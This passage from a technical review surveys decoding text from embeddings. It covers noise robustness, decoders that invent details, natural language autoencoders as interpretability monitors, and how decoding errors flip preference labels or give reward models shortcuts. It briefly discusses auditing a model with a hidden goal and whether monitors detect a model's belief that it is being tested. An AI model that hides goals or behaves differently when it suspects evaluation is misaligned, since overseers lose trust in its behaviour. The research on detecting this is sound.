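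Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, use a similar loss for a ByteDance model that generates text by diffusion, turning random noise into meaningful vectors in small steps. To the reconstruction and KL terms they add a masking loss, which requires the model to fill in hidden words, because the encoder could otherwise lose a text's meaning while the decoder memorised its surface wording.

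The generator's vectors become useless if the encoder and decoder change how they use the latent space. Guo and colleagues keep training the autoencoder alongside the generator, so they penalise the encoder for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Their autoencoder's latent sequence is as long as the token sequence, so decoding it is much easier than recovering a whole response from one vector.

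### Noise tests on SONAR

Meta's SONAR is closer to having one embedding per text. It encodes a sentence as 1,024 numbers, and its text decoder writes the sentence from that vector alone. Its developers trained the encoder and decoder together to translate between English and 200 languages and to restore corrupted text, with an extra loss on the distance between embeddings.

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, built a model that predicts the SONAR embedding of the next sentence. A prediction is never exact, so they measured how well SONAR's decoder tolerates errors. They first rescaled each coordinate of an embedding x to a common range, and then mixed in noise:

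noisy vector = √(1 − α) · x + √α · ε

The coordinates of ε come from a standard normal distribution, and α sets the amount of noise. The fragility of a text is the negative of the average similarity between it and the texts decoded from its noisy vectors. The test covered 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. The two measures of similarity were BLEU and the cosine similarity from an unrelated embedding model.

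Even the lowest noise level, α = 0.1, is substantial. The formula multiplies the vector by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is close to the noise that CALM tolerates if the rescaled coordinates have a typical size of about 1. At α = 0.9, it multiplies the vector by only 0.32 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.95. A fragility score averages over all levels, so it depends heavily on vectors that are mostly noise and isn't a good guide to the effect of rounding.

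BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, which suggests that the decoder lost the exact wording before the meaning. Scores also varied widely between texts. The most fragile 5% were typically web links, references, identification codes, numbers and text that switched between languages. Short technical phrases could be more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length.

Longer sentences were also more fragile. Their BLEU was only 1–2% lower without noise but fell much more with it, so a test on unaltered vectors would have missed most of the problem. Barrault and colleagues conclude that sentences over 250 characters can be extremely challenging, and they split their training text into pieces of at most 200 characters.

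They then trained a new English decoder on SONAR embeddings with added noise. The table gives BLEU scores for unaltered embeddings from four collections of text.

| Decoder | Flores | CNN DailyMail | Gutenberg | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Trained with noise | 88.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

The new decoder's scores also fell much more slowly as noise increased. The encoder stayed the same, so at least part of the original fragility came from the decoder. But the new decoder also specialised in English and was trained on text similar to what it would later produce, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the noise.

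Even the better scores leave many differences in wording. One wrong token in the middle of a 20-token sentence lowers BLEU to about 86, so an average of 88 could mean nearly one changed token per sentence, or that 70% of sentences were perfect and the rest scored 60. Many of the changes may be harmless, because SONAR's decoder learned to translate and tends to paraphrase, but for preference data one would need to know how many change the meaning.

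### Noise in a chain of reasoning

In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested how noise affects final answers. They trained GPT-2 to encode one step of a written solution as the hidden state of its last token, and to decode the step from that state. On new steps, the decoded text matched the original exactly 98.5% of the time for school maths problems and for commonsense questions, and 100% of the time for two artificial tasks with restricted language.

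A second model then solved problems by predicting the vector of each next step. In one mode, it used each predicted vector directly for the next prediction. In the other, the decoder first turned the vector into text, and the encoder embedded that text for the next prediction. The noise test added Gaussian noise to vectors with a probability of 50%.

Accuracy fell faster on maths problems than on commonsense questions, probably because maths depends on exact numbers. The mode that decoded each step was more robust on both. Hwang and colleagues explain that decoding maps a slightly wrong vector to an actual sentence, which removes small errors before they can accumulate. Decoding would also remove a small deliberate change to the vector.

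The high exact-match rates come from embeddings trained to reproduce a sentence, while the noise results come from embeddings trained to predict the next step. So these results don't establish that the accurate decoder also tolerates noise.

The next table compares the noise tests.

| System | Text per vector | Numbers per vector | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, plain autoencoder | 4 tokens | 10 | Small errors | Could decode to unrelated tokens |
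| CALM, variational | 4 tokens | 128 | Standard deviation of about 0.3 | Over 99.9% of tokens correct |
| SONAR, original decoder | One sentence | 1,024 | α from 0.1 to 0.9 | Wording degraded faster than meaning |
| SONAR, decoder trained with noise | One sentence | 1,024 | α from 0.1 to 0.9 | Both degraded more slowly |
| Hwang and colleagues | One reasoning step | 768 | Gaussian, with 50% probability | Maths answers degraded fastest |

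The results aren't on a common scale, so they can't show which design is most robust. But they consistently show that good reconstruction without noise is a poor predictor of performance with noise. The SONAR and GPT-2 tests also both suggest that decoders have trouble with numbers.

### Small moves and averages

Random noise tests whether a decoder tolerates errors, but someone who alters a vector on purpose also needs the text to change predictably. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, averaged the SONAR embeddings of mild sentences with those of more intense versions of them. The averages decoded to coherent text of intermediate intensity. This is encouraging for changes of tone, but the evidence is a few examples, and the paired sentences already had much the same content.

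Averaging the embeddings of less similar sentences may work less well. Barrault and colleagues trained one version of their model to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the embedding of the true next sentence. If several different sentences could come next, the prediction that minimises this loss is the average of their embeddings. Other versions used diffusion to generate one plausible embedding. The table gives the average distance to the true embedding on Wikipedia text, first for the predicted vector and then for the embedding of its decoded text.

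| Model | Before decoding | After decoding and embedding again |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.229 | 0.283 |
| Diffusion (two-tower version) | 0.307 | 0.297 |

The first model's vectors were much closer to the true vectors, but most of that advantage disappeared in decoding. Its decoded sentences also had little connection to the preceding text. On a measure of how much the preceding sentences help GPT-2 predict the new one, the first model scored 0.07 and the diffusion model 1.31. Barrault and colleagues suggest that an average of many plausible sentences may not correspond to any relevant point in the embedding space. If so, averaging two very different responses could cause the same problem.

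It is also hard to check automatically whether a small change to an embedding has preserved the text's meaning. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) decoded random vectors drawn from around the SONAR embedding of a question, looking for paraphrases that would confuse an image model. They hand-labelled 310 candidates from their own and competing methods, then had language models judge the same candidates.

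With the best instructions, one of these judges, Qwen3-32B, accepted 95% of the valid paraphrases, but only 53% of the candidates it accepted were valid. Adding a minimum cosine similarity and a check of punctuation and capitalization raised that share to 67%. The candidates came from methods that search for confusing wording, so errors may be rarer among ordinary decoded texts. Still, a developer who filters decoded responses with a language model should first compare the model's judgements with people's.

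### Training through a frozen decoder

A model that predicts or alters embeddings can also learn directly from the text decoded from them. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) still predicts the next sentence's SONAR embedding but changes the loss.

1. The SONAR encoder embeds the sentences so far, and a transformer predicts a vector for the next one.
2. SONAR's text decoder receives this vector and the correct earlier tokens of the next sentence, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.
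3. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens.
4. The training program calculates how the loss depends on the predicted vector by differentiating through the decoder. It then updates the transformer and leaves the decoder unchanged, or "frozen".

In the toy map, suppose the correct sentence is "the dog slept" and the transformer predicts (1.5, 2). After "the", the frozen decoder gives "dog" the probability σ(4(u − 1.5)), where u is the vector's first coordinate. At u = 1.5 the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and its derivative with respect to u is −2. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves u to 1.7, which raises the probability to 0.69 and lowers the loss to 0.37. Training adjusts the transformer's weights to move its prediction in this direction.

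Squared distance penalises all errors of the same length equally. The loss computed through the decoder penalises an error only if it makes the correct text less likely, so it can give no weight to directions that don't affect the text and more weight to those that turn one word into another.

Dragunov and colleagues trained several models on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o rate the continuations (higher scores are better). The table shows the results for the largest size, nominally 900 million parameters.

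| Model | Grammar | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Embedding prediction with diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Embedding prediction with squared distance | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The new loss produced much better text than the other two ways of predicting SONAR embeddings, but an ordinary language model of the same design did even better. That comparison slightly disadvantages SONAR-LLM, which had about 700 million trainable parameters.

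A decoder that is frozen during training keeps its weaknesses. In a separate test with 1.3-billion-parameter models, SONAR-LLM had to find a number in a long text and repeat it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the frozen decoder and 41% when Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder as well. Training the decoder made no significant difference to summaries, so tests on ordinary prose would have given little sign that the frozen decoder handled numbers badly.

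This training method needs a correct text for every predicted vector, and the midpoint between the vectors of two responses has none. A developer could train on real responses that resemble the desired result, but would then have to show that the method still works on vectors that have no correct text.

### Embeddings that nobody trained for decoding

In CALM, SONAR and Hwang and colleagues' autoencoder, the encoder and text decoder were trained together, so the encoder could learn vectors that suited the decoder. A search embedding or a reward model's last-token state comes from an encoder trained for another purpose. The length calculation and the list of requirements apply to these vectors too, but the accuracy and noise figures do not.

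Hwang and colleagues' result shows how much joint training can matter. Their vectors were last-token states of GPT-2, the same type of vector from which Badger's small decoder recovered only 5% of the tokens. The gap between the two results doesn't cleanly measure the effect of joint training, because Badger's texts were much longer and less formulaic than a reasoning step. But it suggests that a last-token state can store a sentence well if training rewards it for doing so.

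Training the text decoder with noise may also work for a frozen search encoder, since Barrault and colleagues did this without changing SONAR's encoder. It could plausibly help the vec2text decoder, which largely failed on noisy GTR-base embeddings after training only on clean ones. However, it could not restore distinctions that the noise had erased. CALM's encoder learned to spread information over many coordinates, which a frozen search encoder may not do.

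Another option is to map the vectors into a space that already has a good decoder, as ALGEN does for text embeddings. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* describes a system that maps an existing vision encoder's output for images and video into SONAR's space, then decodes the result with the text decoder of OmniSONAR, a newer version of SONAR that covers 1,500 languages.

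On two tests of video captioning, this system scored 23.9 and 39.0 BLEU, compared with 19.6 and 30.0 for other recent models. Restoring a word such as "never" in a 300-token answer is a stricter task than captioning, because many different captions would be acceptable for the same video.

Someone who makes preference data can also choose an encoder trained for decoding, such as SONAR. At 10 to 20 tokens per sentence, a 300-token response becomes 15 to 30 SONAR embeddings, one for each sentence, and the sentences are short enough for the decoder to reconstruct fairly well. Altering the response then becomes the hard part, because changing each sentence separately could make the response contradict itself, and changing only one might not affect the quality they want to vary.

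## Fluent text that misstates the vector

A stronger language model makes a text decoder's output read better, but the output may still be unfaithful to the vector. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. Given that sentence's hidden state, a decoder might write only that an award ceremony took place, or write a fluent sentence with the wrong host or date. A reader can tell that the first output is vague but has no reason to doubt the second.

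### Where invented details come from

Bayes' rule separates two influences on a decoder's output:

p(text | vector) ∝ p(vector | text) × p(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a text fits the vector. The second, the prior, is the probability of the text when the vector is unknown. The better a trained decoder predicts its training texts, the closer its probabilities come to the product of these factors, though it doesn't compute each factor separately.

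Suppose the source text is "Okafor has chest pain", and its vector encodes the complaint clearly but contains almost nothing about the name. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three texts are possible.

| Text | Prior | Fit to the vector | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith has chest pain | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 92% |
| Okafor has chest pain | 0.02 | 2 | 0.040 | 7% |
| Smith has a cough | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1% |

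The true text, which names Okafor, fits the vector twice as well as "Smith has chest pain", but the Smith text is 25 times as likely under the prior. The decoder will therefore usually write "Smith has chest pain", taking the complaint from the vector and the name from the prior. For "Okafor" to become the more likely name, the true text would have to fit about 25 times as well, which takes 4.6 bits of information about the name.

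A stronger language model has a better prior, so it gives garbled text a lower probability and guesses better where the context makes a detail predictable. But it can't learn this patient's name from other text. A weak decoder might write "Smoth", which a reader would notice, while a strong one writes "Smith", a plausible name. A decoder that always picks the most probable text will never write the rare name in this example.

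Experiments suggest that priors do override vectors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a controlled test in which the model that wrote the descriptions and the model under study had different knowledge, and the descriptions often reflected what the writing model knew. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, cite a similar earlier finding that familiar word associations can override the information in a hidden state.

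Their own method, Concept Lens, separates generating a text from scoring its fit. A language model generates short concepts such as "black hole", and the method then scores each one by how closely its representation matches the hidden state, regardless of the probability the model gave the phrase. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model. When the method had to generate the concept itself, the range was 23% to 62%. For short phrases, the method was therefore better at scoring the correct concept highly than at generating it.

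### Natural language autoencoders

Labels describing what a hidden state contains are hard to get. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a decoder trained mostly without them. "Activation" here means a hidden state. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

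1. The researchers run the original model on a text, take the hidden state at one position in one layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this vector in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of a few short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description, without the original vector or text, and outputs a vector.
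4. The squared distance between the two vectors is the reconstruction error. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes those with smaller errors more probable.

Unmodified copies wrote nonsense because they had never received a hidden state as input, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at a given point in a text. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial behaviour, which helped keep the descriptions readable.

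They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average state)

If the hidden states have a mean squared distance of 0.50 from their average, and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The first stage of training usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

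Both quantities in the formula are distances between vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the hidden state. Their Claude Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, reports that about 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were true of the source text, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. The prior-filling argument predicts this pattern if a hidden state stores a text's topic more reliably than its specifics.

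### Rebuilding a vector from false statements

The Alignment Forum post reports a direct test of whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second NLA, they asked Claude to write false statements about each text for the first stage of training, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in the resulting descriptions.

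| First-stage descriptions | FVE after first stage | Final FVE | Claims judged true after first stage | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final scores are almost equal, but the share of true claims differs by a factor of ten. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction and made the descriptions less accurate.

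One reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the source text correctly. Another NLA, trained only on the paragraph about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so the other paragraphs seem to add little to reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration for that model, and the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The 7.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about larger systems, but the comparison between the two rows doesn't depend on it.

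In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions of a released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA to a false alternative and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control with topics known to be in the hidden state, it detected only 28%. Reconstruction still worked when the whole description was paraphrased but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the general subject.

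Many of the specific facts may also have been missing from the hidden state. A probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden states, was about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. But the hidden state may still contain facts that a linear probe can't recover, and Dingeto found that the model's output layer could use some of these specifics to predict the next token.

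*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates finding the right hidden state from getting the facts right. For each of 40 conversations, the NLA's reconstructor turned the correct description and eight descriptions of other conversations into vectors. The vector from the correct description was closer to the original state in all 320 comparisons. A second test compared the correct description with a fluent copy that had one claim made false. The correct description's vector was closer in only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. That is 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

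The second test used only 35 cases from one released NLA and assumed that the NLA's own description was true. If that description already contained errors, the labels were less accurate and the comparison less reliable. Still, comparing the reconstructor's output with the original hidden state, which a human reader can't do, barely distinguished the versions.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

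In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that better training would not close this gap. For example, a description might have two clauses: a hidden state responds to words like "sorry", and it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to locate the state from the first clause alone, in which case the second can be false without increasing the reconstruction error. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, the error depends on where its wording moves the vector, so a false clause with similar wording can do equally well. An experimenter can test the second clause by changing the hidden state and checking whether the model stops softening bad news, but the reconstruction error doesn't measure this.

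The developers' evidence for usefulness comes mainly from tests of this other kind. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme accordingly. In another case, early versions of the model answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

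They also gave an automated auditor a model with a hidden goal. Auditors with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, which auditors with earlier tools had not reliably done. This is good evidence that NLAs help an investigation, but weaker evidence that their descriptions are faithful. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the hidden goal, and some of what it wrote could have come from that knowledge rather than from the hidden state it was describing.

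Šekrst and Geld accept that the case studies found real things but point out that other methods confirmed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking the resulting hypotheses independently. The two sides disagree more about cases with no independent check. For example, the descriptions mentioned testing more often in artificial evaluations than in ordinary use, even when the model itself never brought up testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a hidden state encoding only the artificial style of the prompt would give the same results.

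That dispute is about what a hidden state does inside the model. Someone decoding a stored response only needs the decoded text to match the content of the response. The results on false names and details are more relevant here, and they are less favourable.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured usefulness more systematically on Qwen3-8B. Mossing also worked on the original method. In one test, Qwen had to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. It did better with NLA descriptions of four to eight hidden states from the text than with the text itself, for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen couldn't readily report. That information could also be inferred from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did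 much better than Qwen when given the text alone.

In another test, scores for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Scores for naming a book's period or the technique behind a maths answer rose at first and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. The version with the lowest reconstruction error may therefore not be the most useful.

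Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbaliser for claims that a language model could confirm from the text, and penalised it for false ones. Doing this for the last fifty steps of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, an easy way to avoid false claims.

### A method for inventing less

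Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce invented content with a method called AVPO. Its decoder first learns to reconstruct a source text of up to 64 tokens from the hidden state of the last token. It then writes eight versions of each training text. The researchers score each version on whether another model can answer a question about the main idea from the decoded text alone, whether it can answer one about a detail, and how well the names and numbers match the original. They pair high-scoring versions with low-scoring ones for direct preference optimization and repeat the process for several rounds.

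The baselines were decoders that take a hidden state and a question and output an answer directly. On 1,560 test texts, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, the best baseline (UAV) scored 0.45 out of 1 on main ideas and 0.53 on details. AVPO scored 0.42 and 0.50 before preference training, and 0.59 and 0.62 after four rounds. Qwen3-32B provided the scores for both training and the final test, so part of the gain may come from AVPO learning to write text that it scores highly.

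The test for invented content used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text none of the decoders had trained on. The final row shows the results of answering with no information about the patient.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Key medical finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 4% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 1% |
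| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 2% |
| AVPO, before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 11% |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 12% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

AVPO's output contained far fewer invented names than the baselines' output, but mostly because it left names out. Preference training can't explain the difference, since AVPO produced few invented names before that training and slightly more after it. The design is a more likely reason, because a decoder that writes out the text can omit a name, while one that has to answer a question about the name will nearly always supply one.

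Preference training also lowered the decoder's accuracy on the patient's sex to 70%, the same as with no information. On the main test set, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word runs were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%. For preference data, AVPO's omissions are probably safer than invented names, but the method recovers few specific details.

### Checks on a decoded text

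The most direct check is to encode the decoded text and compare the result with the original vector, as in the film experiments, but text with a false detail can still score well. A more informative check is to change one name or number in a copy of the decoded text, encode both versions, and see which is closer to the original vector. If both are about equally close, the vector doesn't determine that detail and the decoder probably filled it in. This check takes one comparison per detail and can't reveal facts that the decoder left out.

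A round trip is less trustworthy if the decoder and the model that rebuilds the vector were trained together. Using artificial texts whose facts were all known, Dingeto found that such pairs developed private codes, in which false wording still let the reconstructor recover the vector. The output of a separately trained reconstructor depended much less on the false wording in the same descriptions, but still depended on the true claims. Such codes may be rarer in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their NLAs' descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which would be unlikely if odd word choices carried the information.

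A user can also decode the same vector several times with random sampling and keep only the details that recur. This catches inventions when many alternatives are about equally probable, because the samples will differ. It fails when the prior strongly favours one wrong answer. In the patient's name example, each sample has a 93% chance of containing "Smith", so all ten samples agree on the wrong name 47% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. This check needs several hidden states from the same text, which a database with one embedding per document doesn't have.

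The third check is to write texts that contain random four-digit numbers or made-up names, encode them, and count how many of these planted facts the decoder returns. A decoder is very unlikely to guess such a number, so correct ones almost certainly come from the vector. For facts that are easier to guess, such as a patient's sex, one should also decode vectors from unrelated texts to see how often the prior is right by itself. Planted facts give an error rate for a type of detail but can't show which details are wrong in a particular output. Altered vectors have no source text to plant facts in, and their error rate may be higher.

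Where the user controls the encoder, Dingeto proposes training it so that a probe can read chosen facts directly from the hidden state. After this training in Pythia-160M, a small model, an independent probe scored a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The probe still separated true claims from false ones after an adversary had edited the descriptions to make false claims reconstruct well. But the method covers only facts chosen before training, so it can't help with existing embeddings.

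## How decoding errors change preference pairs

When a developer makes preference data from altered embeddings, the decoder produces the text, but the labels come from the original responses. A decoding error can make a label wrong by changing which text is better. It can also leave a mark that identifies the rejected text, and a reward model may then learn to detect that mark instead of response quality.

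### One pair through the pipeline

In the earlier pair about the wine stain, the preferred response recommends salt and cold water, and the rejected one recommends buying another shirt.

1. An encoder embeds both responses.
2. A developer shifts each vector slightly.
3. A text decoder writes a new response from each shifted vector.
4. Each new response takes the label of the response it came from.
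5. A reward model trains on the new pair.

Let the true reward of a response be the score that a well-informed judge would give it, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry loss, and let m be the true margin between the original responses. Steps 2 and 3 change the true reward of the preferred response by d⁺ and that of the rejected response by d⁻. The new margin is

m + d⁺ − d⁻

and the old label is correct only if this is above zero. The table shows some invented examples for a pair with m = 1.

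| Change to the text | d⁺ | d⁻ | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses become equally clumsy | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| The rejected response gains a useful tip | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both get worse, the preferred one more so | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Cold water" becomes "hot water" in the preferred response | −1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the first row, decoding errors make both responses much worse but cancel out, so the label stays correct. In the last row, an error in a single word makes the label wrong, and the reward model learns to prefer advice that can set the stain.

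Labels go wrong when the shifts within a pair are unequal, so a decoder's average quality doesn't determine how many labels it makes wrong. Even a perfect decoder wouldn't remove the problem, because the deliberate alteration in step 2 can change the true rewards by itself.

### Random errors flip close pairs

Suppose d⁺ and d⁻ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Their difference has a standard deviation of s√2, so the order of the pair flips with probability

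Φ(−m / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| True margin m | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% | 44% |
| 1 | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8% |

Close pairs flip far more often than clear ones. The same decoder could therefore preserve most preferences in a dataset that pairs helpful answers with insults, but reverse many in a dataset where the paired answers differ only slightly. None of the decoder studies described so far measured s, so the table shows how the flip rate depends on the two quantities but doesn't estimate it for any real decoder.

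Assuming that the two shifts are independent probably overstates the flip rate. Both responses answer the same prompt and pass through the same decoder, which may get the same chemical names or numbers wrong in each. If the two shifts have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 1 and m = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 lowers the flip rate from 24% to 6%.

The assumption of a zero average shift is probably too optimistic. When a vector doesn't determine a detail, a decoder tends to fill it in with something typical. If typical text has middling quality, decoding will make excellent responses worse and may make poor ones better. If this reduces the margin from 1 to 0.5, independent random shifts of standard deviation 0.5 will flip 24% of pairs instead of 8%.

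### What flipped labels do to a learned preference

Judges often disagree, so a reward model learns from proportions. If 90% of judges prefer response A to response B, a model with enough data learns a margin equal to the log-odds, ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Now suppose decoding flips each label with probability f, whichever response the judge preferred. If the true share for A is p, the share in the data is

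p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p).

With p = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the observed share is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the log-odds fall to 1.52. With f = 0.24, the share is 0.71 and the log-odds are 0.89.

A still beats B as long as fewer than half the labels flip, so the reward model can still rank responses correctly even as their scores move closer together. The smaller gaps matter if a developer weighs the score against something else, such as a penalty for long answers. Flips also limit how large the gaps can be. At a flip rate of 10%, even a unanimous preference appears in the data as 90%, so the model can't learn a margin above 2.20.

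Flips shrink some margins by a larger proportion than others. Suppose A beats B by a true margin of 1 and B beats C by 1, so A beats C by 2. After 10% flips, the log-odds in the data are 0.776 for each of the first two pairs and 1.416 for the third. The first two add up to 1.552 instead of 1.416, so no set of three scores fits all the comparisons. The model can only approximate them, even though the original preferences were consistent.

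Noisy labels are also less informative. Flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies the distance between the observed share and 50% by 1 − 2f, so detecting a slight preference as reliably as before takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 3.7 times at 24%. By this measure, 3,700 decoded pairs with 24% flips would be about as useful as 1,000 clean ones, not counting any benefit from the decoded pairs' variety.

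These calculations use one flip rate for every pair. With normal shifts, close pairs flip more often, so a model would lose fine distinctions first and might still do well on an easy test.

### Decoding only the rejected responses

A developer might keep the human-written preferred responses and decode only the rejected ones, to get wrong answers easily. Every decoder artifact would then appear in the rejected responses.

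Suppose the reward model scores a response as

r(y) = g(y) + w·a(y)

where g is its judgement of the content, and a is 1 if the text has some mark of the decoder and 0 otherwise. The mark could be a repeated phrase, or a common name where people would have written a rare one. If every decoded response has it and no human response does, the margin for each pair is g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) − w. Making w more negative increases the margin on every pair in the dataset, so gradient descent keeps doing so.

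This shortcut can bring the loss below what a perfect model of the preferences would achieve. A model that uses only the mark, with w set to −3, has a margin of 3 on every pair and a loss of 0.05. If judges agree only 90% of the time, a perfect model of the preferences that doesn't use the mark can't get below 0.33, because it can't predict their disagreements. The mark identifies the rejected response even when judges disagree, because the decoder processed whichever response the judge rejected.

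The mark also slows learning from content, because the loss pushes less on a pair as its margin grows. The strength of the push is 0.50 at a margin of 0 but only 0.05 at a margin of 3, so once the model relies on the mark to widen the margin, little push remains.

A test on held-out pairs from the same pipeline would show accuracy near 100% and reveal none of this. On ordinary responses, where neither text has decoding errors, the model would have to judge content, which it does poorly. It would also give a lower score to a good human answer that happened to repeat a phrase.

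### Decoding both responses, or one at random

If both responses in a pair have the mark, w cancels out of the margin and the pair doesn't change it. To avoid a bias across the dataset, the mark must also be equally common in preferred and rejected responses, which decoding both doesn't guarantee. Text decoders make more errors on longer texts, so if the preferred responses are mostly longer, they will contain more errors. Suppose the mark appears independently in 60% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones. Only the preferred response has it in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 16%. If content doesn't help predict the preference in these pairs, the loss is lowest at w = ln(36/16) = 0.81, and the reward model gives a higher score to text with decoding errors.

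Another option is to decode only one response per pair, choosing which one by coin toss. The mark then appears equally often on the winning and losing sides, so it doesn't predict the label. Only one random shift enters the margin, so the flip rate falls from Φ(−m/(s√2)) to Φ(−m/s). For m = 1 and s = 0.5, it falls from 8% to 2%.

However, an average loss of quality no longer cancels when only one response is decoded. If decoding also lowers a response's true reward by 0.5 on average, decoding the preferred response flips 16% of pairs and decoding the rejected one flips 0.1%. Choosing between them at random flips 8%, the same as decoding both. Decoding both responses is safer when the decoder consistently damages quality, and decoding one at random is safer when its errors are small on average but unpredictable.

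Neither design teaches the reward model to penalize the decoder's flaws, because flawed text is chosen about as often as it is rejected. Mixing in original pairs with human labels would help only if some of those pairs contain similar flaws.

### Do reward models use surface features?

The danger of one-sided decoding depends on how readily reward models learn from features that have little to do with quality. Preference data already contains many such features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in unlabelled examples and write each as a short program that returns true or false. They kept a pattern if its association with the label passed a significance test and held up on separate examples.

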